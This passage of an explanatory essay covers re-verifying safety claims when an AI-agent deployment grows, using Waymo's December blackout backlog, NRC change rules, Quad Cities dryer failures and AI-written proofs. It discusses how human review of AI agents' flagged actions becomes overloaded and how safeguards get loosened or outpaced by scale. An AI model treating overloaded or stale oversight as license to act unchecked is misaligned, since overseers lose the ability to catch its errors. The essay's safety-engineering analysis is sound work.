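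Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to tell the commission how many cars had stopped, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later Waymo disclosed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, though it said some had other causes, such as traffic or other drivers' behaviour. In more than 96% of the stops the car drove on by itself, and people retrieved the other cars, including some that had parked out of the way.

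Public accounts soon confused these numbers. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote in its summary of a March hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars. There were 829 cars, which stopped an average of 1.9 times each. SFCTA also counted at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage, but CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* described the same number as cars stopped in intersections.

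Waymo's filing doesn't include answer times, so the best evidence of long delays comes from the city. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thought the true number was higher because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

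Waymo's hotline for emergency services also fell behind. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo had six months' notice that this queue could fail under pressure, because on 8 June 2025 dispatchers had made five calls without an effective response and the mayor had to send a text.

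Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing that cars already carrying passengers continued their trips. The others still had to park or reach a depot. Some cars would have met more dark signals on the way, so the requests didn't stop as soon as the service closed to new customers.

### Whether 70 agents were too few

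On 17 February, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) disclosed that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The number on duty during the December blackout may have been different, and the fleet was smaller then, at more than 2,500 vehicles according to the Cyprus Mail. To keep 70 agents on duty day and night, Waymo needs to employ several times as many, though Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* later treated 70 as the total it employs.

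A rough calculation suggests that 70 agents might have been enough. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo put the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". If all 7,000 crossings had required a check and each check had kept an agent busy for 30 seconds, the total would have been about 58 hours of work. Even if all of it had arrived within one hour, 70 agents would have been busy 83% of the time, the same as the reviewers in Claim B.

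The calculation leaves out requests from other cities, repeat requests from the same car, and cars that never got across. It still suggests that something besides the number of agents went wrong. Checks may have taken much longer than usual, because a dark, crowded intersection is harder to judge than a normal one. It may also be that only some of the 70 agents could handle these requests. Waymo's system sends each request to an agent certified for that kind of task, and splitting staff into groups makes waits longer.

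The system may also have handled the backlog badly. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wrote that he had seen poor methods of sorting and assigning such requests across the industry, and that these could make delays keep growing. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival can waste an agent's time, because a car at the back of a jam still can't move if it gets its answer first.

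Outsiders can't test these explanations without knowing how many requests arrived per hour. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies it asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

Waymo told the senator that it plans staffing from request rates by city and time of day and from forecasts of trips and mileage. It also said that software improvements had reduced requests per mile, so staffing need not grow as fast as the fleet. That is reasonable for ordinary days, when requests from different cars are largely unrelated. In a blackout, hundreds of cars can request help with the same problem within an hour, and a larger fleet in the same city raises that peak even if the average car rarely requests help.

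### Lost mobile service or too many requests

The blackout also disrupted mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), published two days later, reported that experts suspected the cars had lost contact with remote staff. A Waymo spokesperson partly supported this, telling Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. In a blog post the next day, Waymo blamed a spike in requests, and in its January filing it blamed the volume of requests without mentioning mobile service. In March, CBS News reported that the cars had lost communication when the 5G network failed, and also that Waymo said its system had been overwhelmed.

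A complete loss of contact doesn't fit the evidence very well. Waymo's cars are designed to find a safe place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection, yet many waited in traffic lanes. In most of the recorded stops, the car also drove on afterward. However, an intermittent connection could have produced the same pattern.

The two explanations can both be true. If a poor connection doubles the time an agent spends on each request, the same agents can handle only half as many, and a surge they might otherwise have managed becomes a backlog. Most likely, the surge was the main cause and patchy mobile service made it worse, though nobody outside Waymo can estimate by how much.

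### A safeguard outgrown or a safeguard loosened

In its blog post, Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation check out of caution during early deployment and was now refining it "to match our current scale". By the end of January, it could mark a region as having a blackout, which gave the cars more context and reduced the number of requests. It had also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. At the hearing in March, a Waymo product director told the city's supervisors that in a regionwide outage, the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, as quoted by Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

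One interpretation is that Waymo had outgrown the check. When the company was young and had few cars, it could ask a person about every unusual intersection. Its software has since improved, and Waymo says the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to skip the human check. Remote staff also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators* describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it incorrect information. If agents nearly always tell a car at a dark signal to go, the delay may add more danger than the check removes.

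The other interpretation is that Waymo loosened a safeguard because it couldn't staff it. The check remained in place until the evening the queue overflowed, and the company announced the change three days later. It gave scale as the reason and didn't publish new evidence that the cars could cross safely without help. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives also declined to tell supervisors when the company would increase capacity. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to expand its staff and be able to bring in many more people in an emergency.

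The order of events fits the second interpretation better, but the decision may still have been correct. Waymo replaced a safety guarantee based on review capacity with one that has to be based on measurement. The most useful evidence would be how often remote agents told a car not to cross a dark signal and how often they were right, but Waymo hasn't published this. It does report 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles, but that figure covers all kinds of driving, and the cars had the check available at dark signals.

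ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that Waymo cars were involved in more gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. This suggests that fixing one kind of surge leaves others unresolved. It doesn't prove that the changes failed, because a holiday crowd can stop cars for reasons unrelated to dark traffic signals.

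The invented company could face the same choice at 80 instances. Suppose its reviewers have approved the last 10,000 flagged actions without finding a serious error, and a manager proposes to drop the review. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 flagged actions could still be seriously wrong. At 240 flagged actions an hour, day and night, that rate would mean up to 1.7 serious errors a day. The limit in Claim C is about 0.3 a year.

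## Deciding which changes must trigger re-verification

A trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that makes re-verification compulsory. The invented company has none, so nobody has to reopen Claims A, B and C when someone requests 80 instances. To write a trigger, the company must choose which number to watch, how close that number can get to the edge of the verified range before re-verification is required, and who may waive the requirement.

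### What to watch, and how early

The limit is the easiest number to monitor. When an engineer changes `instances: 40` to 80, a program can compare the new value with the verified one and block the change before it affects any customer. But activity can also grow without anyone editing the limit. If a software update makes each instance twice as fast, the company gets twice as many actions and flags with the limit still at 40.

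A utilisation trigger catches more changes, because utilisation combines several numbers. Suppose the instance count, the flags from each instance and the time per review all rise by 7%. Each change looks minor, but together they raise the reviewers' utilisation from 83% to 102%. However, hurried reviews lower the measured utilisation, so the trigger is furthest from firing when the reviews are least reliable. The company should therefore calculate utilisation using five minutes per review or the actual time, whichever is longer.

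For Claim C, the number to watch is total exposure, meaning actions per year, along with the kinds of customer those actions serve.

Incidents are the worst trigger to rely on alone, because they come late. At the highest error rate Claim C allows, 40 instances together make an unflagged serious error about once in seven years. If the true rate were three times as high, the company would still wait more than two years, on average, for the first one, and might not notice it. Near misses come sooner, and a refused request for a 65th lock is a good reason to reopen Claim A even if no customer has lost anything.

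How early a trigger should fire depends mostly on how long re-verification takes. If the company grows by 7% a month and re-verification takes three months, the company will be about 1.23 times its present size (1.07³) by the end. It must therefore start re-verification at about 32 instances to stay within 40 until the work is finished. Claims B and C need an extra margin because they rely on estimated numbers. Claim A doesn't, because its proof sets the limit at exactly 40 instances.

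### Small raises add up

Suppose the company requires re-verification for any raise of more than 10%, and measures each raise from the current setting. It then grows in steps of about 7%:

40 → 43 → 46 → 49 → 52 → 56 → 60 → 64 → 69 → 74 → 79

After ten raises the count has nearly doubled, and no single raise has crossed the trigger. The first raise went beyond what the model check behind Claim A covered. The third pushed reviewer utilisation past 100%, and after the eighth the agents could need more locks than the 64-entry table can hold. Each approver could truthfully have called their step a small change to a working system.

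Measured from the last verified value, the same 10% trigger is 44 instances, and the second raise takes the limit past it. The baseline should move only when someone renews the evidence. A successful raise doesn't count as renewal, because a few weeks without incidents are very weak evidence about rare errors and can't extend a proof to cover a higher limit.

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues has the right structure for a re-verification trigger. It allows additional training using up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training run, and requires a new safety case once the developer has used that up. The allowance covers all additional training combined, so ten small training runs would draw on the same allowance as one large run.

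### Triggers for the three claims

The company's triggers might look like this:

| Claim | Re-verify before | Also re-verify if |
|---|---|---|
| A | Any rise above 40 instances | The lock library changes, or agents gain another way to edit accounts |
| B | Any queue depth above 60, or any change to the pause rule | Utilisation averages more than 90% over a week, or the average review takes less than four minutes |
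| C | Any session longer than 50 actions, or any change of model or prompt | More than 1% of actions come from a kind of customer the tests didn't cover, or planned actions exceed 14.6 million a year |

The 90% threshold for Claim B is a judgement. The 44th instance would cross it, but one reviewer's sick day would not move the weekly average far enough, and staff would soon ignore a trigger that fired on every sick day. The company can keep the wait from growing on those days by tying the queue depth to the number of reviewers, at five places each. With 11 reviewers, the depth drops to 55 and the wait at a full queue is still 25 minutes.

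The 1% threshold for Claim C comes from the earlier example of new customers whose actions go wrong ten times as often. If they account for 1% of actions, the overall error rate rises by 9%, which leaves time for testing. Claim C is a rate per action, so it stays true above the other threshold, 14.6 million actions a year. But above that volume, serious errors could exceed the accepted limit of 0.146 a year, so whoever accepted that limit should get to decide again.

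Some waivers are reasonable. If a bank's systems fail and thousands of customers need refunds that day, the company may want more agents before it can finish a check. Someone who isn't responsible for sales should sign the waiver, with a written reason and an end date on which the limit drops back automatically. A waiver shouldn't move the baseline, so after a waived raise from 40 to 46, the next increase is still measured from 40. Claim A should probably have no waiver, because a proof gives no estimate of how likely failure is just outside its range, so the person signing couldn't know what risk they were accepting.

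### How American nuclear plants sort their changes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a maximum heat output in each American reactor's licence. Many of the analyses in the plant's safety argument depend on that limit, so the operator needs permission for even a small increase. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants* counts 171 approved increases, or "uprates", by January 2022, which added about as much capacity as eight new reactors.

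The work required depends on the size of the uprate. Operators achieve increases below 2% by measuring the flow of water into the reactor more precisely, so they know better how close the plant is to its limit. Increases of 2% to 7% usually need new instrument settings, and larger ones, up to 20%, usually need major new equipment. Since 3 December 2026, contested cases about the two smaller categories have followed an expedited hearing track, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

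Most other changes fall under 10 CFR 50.59, a rule that lets the operator judge whether it needs permission. The rule, set out in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, requires the operator to apply for a licence amendment if the change affects the plant's technical specifications or meets any of eight tests. Four of the tests cover "more than a minimal increase" in how often accidents or malfunctions happen or how much harm they do. The other four cover new types of accident, malfunctions with new results, changes to the design limits of the barriers that contain radioactive material, and departures from the approved methods of calculation.

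If a change meets none of the tests, the operator can go ahead, but it must keep a written evaluation explaining why and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. The rule also covers procedures, including the staff actions and response times that the safety analysis assumes. A similar rule at the invented company would cover the five-minute review as well as the software. It would also stop the move to 80 instances, because the expected number of serious errors doubles and the lock table could fail in a way nobody has analysed.

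The test about calculation methods is worth copying. A company whose old calculation would trigger re-verification may be tempted to find a new one that wouldn't. The new method may be sound, but someone should approve it separately from the higher limit it would permit.

### When a rule permits drift

When the NRC adopted the present version of 50.59, it explained in the Federal Register (1999) that a rise in a number does not count as an increase if the number stays within the value that the safety analysis assumed. This is the same as letting a limit move freely inside its verified range.

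The NRC also defined a "minimal" increase in the radiation dose from an accident numerically. The increase may use up at most 10% of the margin between the calculated dose and the regulatory limit, and the new dose may not exceed a guideline for that kind of accident, which is lower than the limit. In one NRC example, an accident with spent fuel would give a person at the site boundary a thyroid dose of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose). The regulatory limit is 300 rem and the guideline is 75 rem. A change that raised the dose to 65 rem would need approval, because the increase of 40 rem is more than 10% of the 275 rem margin.

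The operator could raise the dose further in two steps. It could first go from 25 to 50 without approval, because the increase of 25 is less than the 27.5 allowed. It could then go from 50 to 70, because the increase of 20 is less than 10% of the remaining 250. The NRC gives that second step as an example of a permitted change. The dose would then be above 65, and no one outside the company would have reviewed either step beforehand.

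This is possible because the rule compares each change with the plant as it now is, including all earlier changes. That comparison is useful because an engineer who judged a new pump against the original drawings might miss how it interacts with equipment installed since. But the current plant is a poor baseline for deciding how much has changed since the last independent review, so a safety case also needs a comparison with the system as it was at that review.

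Graham Wallis, a member of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, warned in comments attached to the committee's *Proposed Final Rule* (1999) that a succession of 10% cuts would in effect reduce a margin to zero. If each change cut the remaining margin by the full 10%, 35% of the original would remain after ten changes and less than 10% after 22. Wallis added that margins exist because predictions are uncertain, so reducing one makes sense only if the uncertainty has fallen, and he knew of no argument that it had. The smallest power uprates do meet this condition, because they rely on better measurement.

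The committee as a whole thought the NRC hadn't justified the 10% figure. Some members considered the worry about drift overblown, since the guideline value still stops it (at 75 rem in the example). They had a point, and the operator also recalculates the dose at every step, which the invented company didn't do in its ten raises. A fixed ceiling makes small steps much less dangerous, provided somebody has verified the system up to that ceiling.

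The rule may soon become looser. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the NRC proposed in July to let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. In 1999 the NRC declined to allow this without more fundamental changes to the rule. Operators with an approved programme for checking their models could also change calculation methods that now need NRC review. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman said he was aiming for the commission to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

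### Quad Cities, where the trigger worked and the review missed the damage

In December 2001 the NRC allowed Quad Cities, a nuclear plant in Illinois, to raise the output of each of its two reactors from 2,511 to 2,957 megawatts of heat, an increase of 17.8%. According to an NRC document on the application, the plant's owner, Exelon, used a general method for large uprates that the NRC had already approved, and both Exelon and the NRC drew on earlier uprates at three other plants.

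Raising a reactor's power produces more steam, and the steam moves faster. A steam dryer, a large metal structure above the reactor core, removes water droplets from the steam. The dryer has no safety function, but it has to stay in one piece so that fragments don't travel around the plant.

NRC (2004) describes three failures in about 18 months:

- In June 2002, a few months after Unit 2 was refuelled and uprated, a cover plate broke off its dryer and steam carried pieces into a main steam pipe. Exelon fitted thicker plates with stronger welds and monitored the reactor more closely.
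- In May 2003 the steam from Unit 2 was again too wet. Exelon cut the power to its old maximum, but the moisture stayed above normal. When engineers opened the reactor in June, they found cracks about 90 inches long in another part of the dryer.
- In the autumn, Unit 1 showed similar symptoms. A piece of its dryer measuring about 6.5 by 9 inches was missing, and an extensive search failed to find it. Exelon concluded that it had sunk to the bottom of the reactor vessel, and restarted the unit without it.

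The vibration in Unit 1 had also damaged a relief valve and several pipe supports. The NRC thought it very unlikely that loose parts would prevent a safe shutdown. But it pointed out that a plant may depend more heavily on equipment such as relief valves after an uprate, so the same power increase could both damage a valve and make it more important.

No one evaded the trigger for review. The uprate needed permission, the operator, Exelon, applied for it, and the NRC reviewed the application. The major safety components got a detailed review, but the NRC acknowledged that it and Exelon had paid less attention to parts without a safety function and to the smaller parts of safety equipment. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2004), a group critical of the uprates, quoted Exelon blaming a "lack of industry experience and knowledge" of this kind of failure. The group believed Exelon was running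 an experiment that filled the gaps in the industry's knowledge.

A trigger should therefore also specify what to recheck. At the invented company, none of the three claims covers the log writer, just as the main safety review didn't cover the dryer. With 80 instances, the log writer will have to write twice as many entries. If it drops some under heavy load, investigators may be unable to reconstruct a serious error. The recheck should cover every component that carries more load after the raise, including those with no safety label.

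Returning to a verified value normally needs no new check and is often the right first response to trouble. But as Unit 2 also shows, it doesn't repair existing damage, such as a cracked dryer or an account that two agents have corrupted.

### Chemical plants and medical devices

American chemical plants that handle large amounts of dangerous substances must follow 29 CFR 1910.119, a workplace safety standard. Its "management of change" section requires a written procedure for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect the process. Before any such change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The section sets no minimum size for a change, and the guidance attached to the standard lists production rates as one source of such changes,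 so running an unchanged plant faster can trigger the procedure.

The standard exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A plant can replace a worn valve with another of the same specification without following the procedure. The invented company could use the same exemption when it restarts a crashed instance.

The exemption for replacements in kind could easily be stretched too far. Adding 40 instances to an existing 40 does not qualify, even if they are all identical, because the new instances replace nothing. Staying within a design specification of up to 100 instances is not enough either. NATS's system was designed for 193 roles but failed at 153. For safety conditions, "in kind" should mean within the verified value.

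The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get some changes approved in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the planned modifications and how each will be developed and tested, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the method in the plan. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it meets the ordinary test, which for many devices is whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

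Such a plan would suit a company that expects to grow. Its safety case could approve any number of instances up to 120 on three conditions: a proof of Claim A that holds for every number of instances, 12 reviewers on shift for every 40 instances, and fresh tests for each new kind of customer. Managers could then raise the limit whenever they met these conditions. But a plan covers only the effects its writers thought of. For example, an author who had never looked inside the lock library would have approved 120 instances without mentioning its table.

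The FDA's tests also apply only to changes to the device, not to wider use of an unchanged device. A program that marks suspicious scans for radiologists could spread from ten hospitals to a hundred without meeting any of these tests, even if some of those hospitals had too few radiologists to check all the scans it marked.

### California's robotaxi rules

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, four months after the Waymo backlog. Manufacturers must now support a permit application with a safety case. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says it expects manufacturers to keep refining the safety case throughout the system's life.

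The California DMV's rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, list the changes that need advance approval. These include new areas, road types or vehicle models, different days or hours of operation, and the removal of a restriction such as one on driving in fog. Raising the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour above the one in the permit also needs approval. For any of these changes, a manufacturer of ordinary passenger cars must submit an updated safety case and test for at least 25,000 miles.

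The speed rule uses the right baseline. The DMV measures increases from the speed in the approved permit, and that baseline changes only after a review. Two raises of 10 miles per hour therefore add up to 20 and require an application.

A company has to apply to run its cars for one more hour on Sundays, but it can triple the number of cars on the same streets without applying, because fleet size is not on the list. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents ordering a smaller fleet as one of several restrictions available to the DMV "when necessary for public safety". The trigger for fleet size is therefore an incident or an identified hazard, which comes after the fleet has grown.

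Another rule partly makes up for this. Since July 2026, manufacturers have had to certify that they have enough staff on their emergency line to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. A larger fleet will usually produce more calls, so a growing company has to add staff to keep meeting that limit. Limiting the wait can work better than limiting the fleet, because it allows for better software as well as more staff. But the 30-second limit applies only to calls from emergency officials, and the rules set no comparable limit for a car waiting for advice at a dark traffic signal.

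### AI laws and company frameworks

Rules written for AI mostly concern what a model can do. The EU AI Act applies a test of "substantial modification" to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow the EU's July 2025 code of practice, which requires them to keep a report on each model's risks up to date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have their own frameworks. The table gives the main test in each, using the April 2025 version for OpenAI and the September 2025 version for Google DeepMind.

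| Rule | What calls for a new assessment | Whether more use of an unchanged model is enough |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A change that the first assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Only if it affects compliance |
| EU code of practice | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for acceptable risk | Possibly, if use has changed "materially" |
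| Anthropic | The passing of three to six months | No separate trigger for growth, but the date arrives anyway |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, an unexpected jump in capability, or a change in deployment that makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable | Arguably, though the examples concern new features and kinds of access |
| Google DeepMind | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | No |

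None of these tests specifies a number of instances, users or requests. The EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, so a lawyer could argue that doubling the instances affects compliance if the people overseeing the system can no longer keep up. But it is unclear whether running more copies counts as a change to the system. An agent that edits customer accounts probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the invented company might never face the question.

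The Act also uses user numbers to help decide whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The European Commission can consider the model's reach, and it presumes a high impact on the market at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This can bring a model under stricter duties once, but the Act doesn't require another review when the model reaches 20,000 or 100,000 users.

The code of practice comes closest to a usage trigger. Its examples of reasons to update a model report include a material change in how people use the model, serious incidents and new capabilities. Developers must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. A careful developer could include a limit on instance count or monitoring backlog among these conditions, so that exceeding it would require an update, but developers could also leave usage out.

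Anthropic moved away from capability levels in 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company's first policy set safeguards for each level and committed it to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Under Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months (thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The latest edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, still centres on Risk Reports. A fixed schedule prevents disputes about whether a change was material. But a company growing 7% a month grows by half in six months, and a report at the end of that period comes after the limits have been raised.

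One element of Google DeepMind's framework refers to size. In 2025, the company said it would extend its safety case reviews to "large-scale" internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. It gave no figure for "large-scale", and outside reviewers of its earlier safety case had struggled to tell how many people "internal deployment" covered.

The emphasis on capability makes sense for risks such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, where one user is enough and the important moment is when the model gains the ability. Usage matters more for failures that are rare in any single conversation. Even the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which sets its risk threshold per year, requires a new case only when its allowance for training or for a year of better tools is used up. Usage could grow tenfold within that year without using up either allowance.

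### Narrow triggers or broad ones

Every re-verification delays a change and takes up safety staff's time. If each new instance earned the invented company £200 a day, holding back 40 of them for six weeks would cost £336,000. Suppose also that the safety staff can assess 40 changes a week and a broad trigger sends them 50. After half a year, 260 changes are waiting, and each new one waits six and a half weeks. The staff will then start to hurry, and will spend the same few minutes on the request for 80 instances as on a change to the log batch size.

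Before 1999, American nuclear operators needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased" at all. The NRC concluded that a strict reading of these words had burdened the industry without clear safety benefits. Britain's nuclear regulator reached a similar view about the operating rules at EDF's power stations.

The argument for broad triggers is that people are bad at predicting which changes matter. Failures followed when Cloudflare's engineers changed a database permission and when NATS added seven roles to a system designed for many more. At Quad Cities, the part that broke had no safety function. A narrow list covers only the dangers its writers already know about, and nobody had thought to list the causes of these three failures. Wallis is also partly right that words like "minimal" are too vague to apply consistently, so operators can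 interpret a narrow trigger however suits them.

The company mostly doesn't have to choose which changes to numerical limits trigger re-verification, because a computer can compare requested values with verified ones almost instantly. It can therefore check every safety condition on every change, and people need to get involved only when a value is out of range. This doesn't work for non-numerical changes, such as a new tool or an edited permission. For those, the best available compromise is probably a short set of questions: does the change add load anywhere, give agents a new way to act, alter who the customers are, or take time from reviewers? An engineer can answer them in five minutes, and the change goes to the safety staff if any answer is "yes" or "don't know".

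These four questions wouldn't catch everything; Cloudflare's engineers might well have answered "no" to all of them. The AI company should therefore keep the written answers, as American nuclear operators have to, and reread them after each incident. If a change caused trouble despite four honest "no" answers, the list needs another question. If staff have reviewed 200 changes because of one question and none needed any work, they can narrow that question.

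## Re-verifying before the limit is raised

The triggers at the invented company now block the move to 80 instances and a queue depth of 600 until somebody has re-verified the claims. The work goes in this order:

1. Find every claim that the change affects.
2. Decide which of the existing evidence still applies.
3. Renew the evidence that doesn't.
4. Test the system at the new limit and beyond it.
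5. Raise the limit in steps, with a hold and a way back at each.
6. Update the safety case.

The company should finish the first four steps for the final limit, 80 instances, before it raises the limit at all. It should not start with the fifth step, raising the limit slightly and watching what happens, as a test, because Claim A has not been proven for 41 instances, let alone 50.

### Which claims and which evidence

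The company should use its record of limits to find the affected claims, rather than relying on the request to raise the limit, because the request omits the lock table. Checking which other components will carry more load adds the log writer to the list.

The remedies are also changes to the system. For example, a larger lock table means a new version of the lock library, which is a trigger for Claim A. The company should therefore settle the whole design before gathering new evidence, because each later fix will put some of that evidence out of date.

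*Learning to Formulate* (2026) uses a strict rule for which evidence carries over. The paper describes AI agents that repeatedly revise programs for AI hardware, with a solver checking each revision. After every change, the software works out again what it has to prove. It reuses an old result only if the formula is the same and the checker, the specification and the solver's settings all match. A question the solver couldn't settle never counts as proved.

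Test results need a similar list of things that must match: the model, the prompt, the tools, the length of sessions, the kinds of customer and the number of agents that share a message board. For the company, the sorting comes out like this:

| Evidence | Does it still apply at 80 instances? |
|---|---|
| Model check at 40 instances | No. It stops at 40 and leaves out the lock table |
| Five minutes per review | Yes, for the present 12 reviewers. New ones will be slower at first |
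| 300 million clean test actions | Yes for the rate per action, if 80 agents on one message board behave like 40. No for the yearly number of errors |
| Log writer | There was never any evidence |

The usual mistake here is to argue that the model hasn't changed, so the tests still apply. That covers one item on the list.

### Safety cases that a computer can read

Sorting evidence by hand is slow, and people forget things. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a safety case made of small records that software can check. Each record contains the name of a property, a description, a way of measuring it, the measured value, the evidence and the context in which the value holds. The evidence includes a hash of the tested file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Records can depend on other records, so they form a graph. When a component changes, the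 software uses the graph to find everything that depends on it and rechecks only that part.

Zhao's demonstration is a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The first 8,000 documents have a factual accuracy of 95%. Somebody adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 80%, and the software calculates the new figure as a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

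It attaches this to the new version of the collection, with links to both older records. A gate can then block any release whose records don't meet the company's policy. After release, a monitor checks a sample of 1,000 live answers and finds that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. A rate over 3% alerts an engineer, and a rate over 4% makes the system return to its previous version.

Zhao presents this as one worked example and doesn't claim that it covers every system. It does show that the bookkeeping can be automatic. But the same design could easily miss a raised limit. Going from 40 instances to 80 doesn't alter the model file, so the hash still matches and the old record still looks valid. Zhao's sample record lists the model type, the dataset and a software version as its context, with no number of instances. The company would have to add the limits itself:

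```
claim: no two instances edit the same account at once
evidence: model-check-A.log
lock_library: 3f9a...
valid_for: instances <= 40
```

The gate can then compare the last line with the deployment file and reject 80. This also fixes the problem at the start of the example, where two people had typed 40 into two files and nothing kept the numbers equal.

Zhao's automatic return to the previous version is also somewhat questionable. In the example, the error rate probably rose because users had started asking about subjects that the documents didn't cover. The older version would get the same questions and might answer them just as badly.

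### What redoing a proof costs

The traditional objection to re-verification is that proofs take too long to redo, and it used to be a strong one. The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of code, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the proofs that it meets its specification run to about 165,000 lines. Estimates of the effort differ, probably because they count different parts of the project. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives about 12 person-years and $350 per line of code, or roughly $3 million, while *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) gives 22 person-years.

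Changes also took a lot of work. When the seL4 team added one feature, a new way for programs to reply to messages, re-verification took about a person-year. Three computer scientists, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, had predicted this in 1979, when they saw no reason to think that verifying a modified program would be any easier than verifying the original. A company growing at 7% a month would more than double in size in the year one person would need to finish such a proof.

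AI has greatly changed these figures within a year. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (February 2026), Paraskevopoulou described a 7,800-line proof about one stage of a compiler. Claude wrote all of it in about 96 hours, under human guidance. Its template was a similar proof about a related stage, which had taken experts several months to write. A company raising a limit is in a similar position, since it also has an old argument to adapt.

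Larger projects followed. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave an AI agent the 4,257 lemmas (smaller theorems) at the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that share memory. The agent proved all of them without expert help. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports the verification of xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 102 days. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000. That figure isn't directly comparable with the $3 million for seL4 because it leaves out the time of the researchers, who sent the agents 6,058 prompts, about 59 a day.

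The most useful example for a growing company is *SafeJIT* (2026), an engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. AI agents guided by one researcher wrote the engine and its proofs in four weeks. They developed each later feature separately and merged it only when the proof covered the engine again, and the project still moved quickly.

Results are worse for large pieces of concurrent code, where several things happen at once. In *VerusWeave* (2026), agents using GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 75–85% of small, focused proofs about such code but only 29–47% of proofs covering a full module. Stronger models would probably do better. Claim A is also about concurrency, but its proof is much closer to the small ones because the lock has one owner field per account and four kinds of step.

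It isn't clear that an old proof helps an AI much. In *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026), agents that had the old proof succeeded in 14 of 24 trials, and agents that started from the specification alone succeeded in 10. But the whole difference came from one component, whose old proof happened to contain useful information about a library. When both groups had that information, the difference disappeared.

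For a claim like Claim A, "too slow" is no longer a convincing reason to skip the proof, because an engineer with an AI agent should expect to spend only days on it. But as Donaldson points out, AI can't reduce the number of states in a system, so a detailed, exhaustive model check at 80 instances may still be infeasible. The company should use AI to write the general proof instead.

Cheaper proofs do nothing for the other two claims. Claim B needs more people, and Claim C needs more tests.

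### Checking that the proof is about the right thing

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its theorem, but not that the theorem is the one the company needs. This was also true of human proofs, but people who spend a year on a proof get to know its theorem well, while people who receive one after four days may not.

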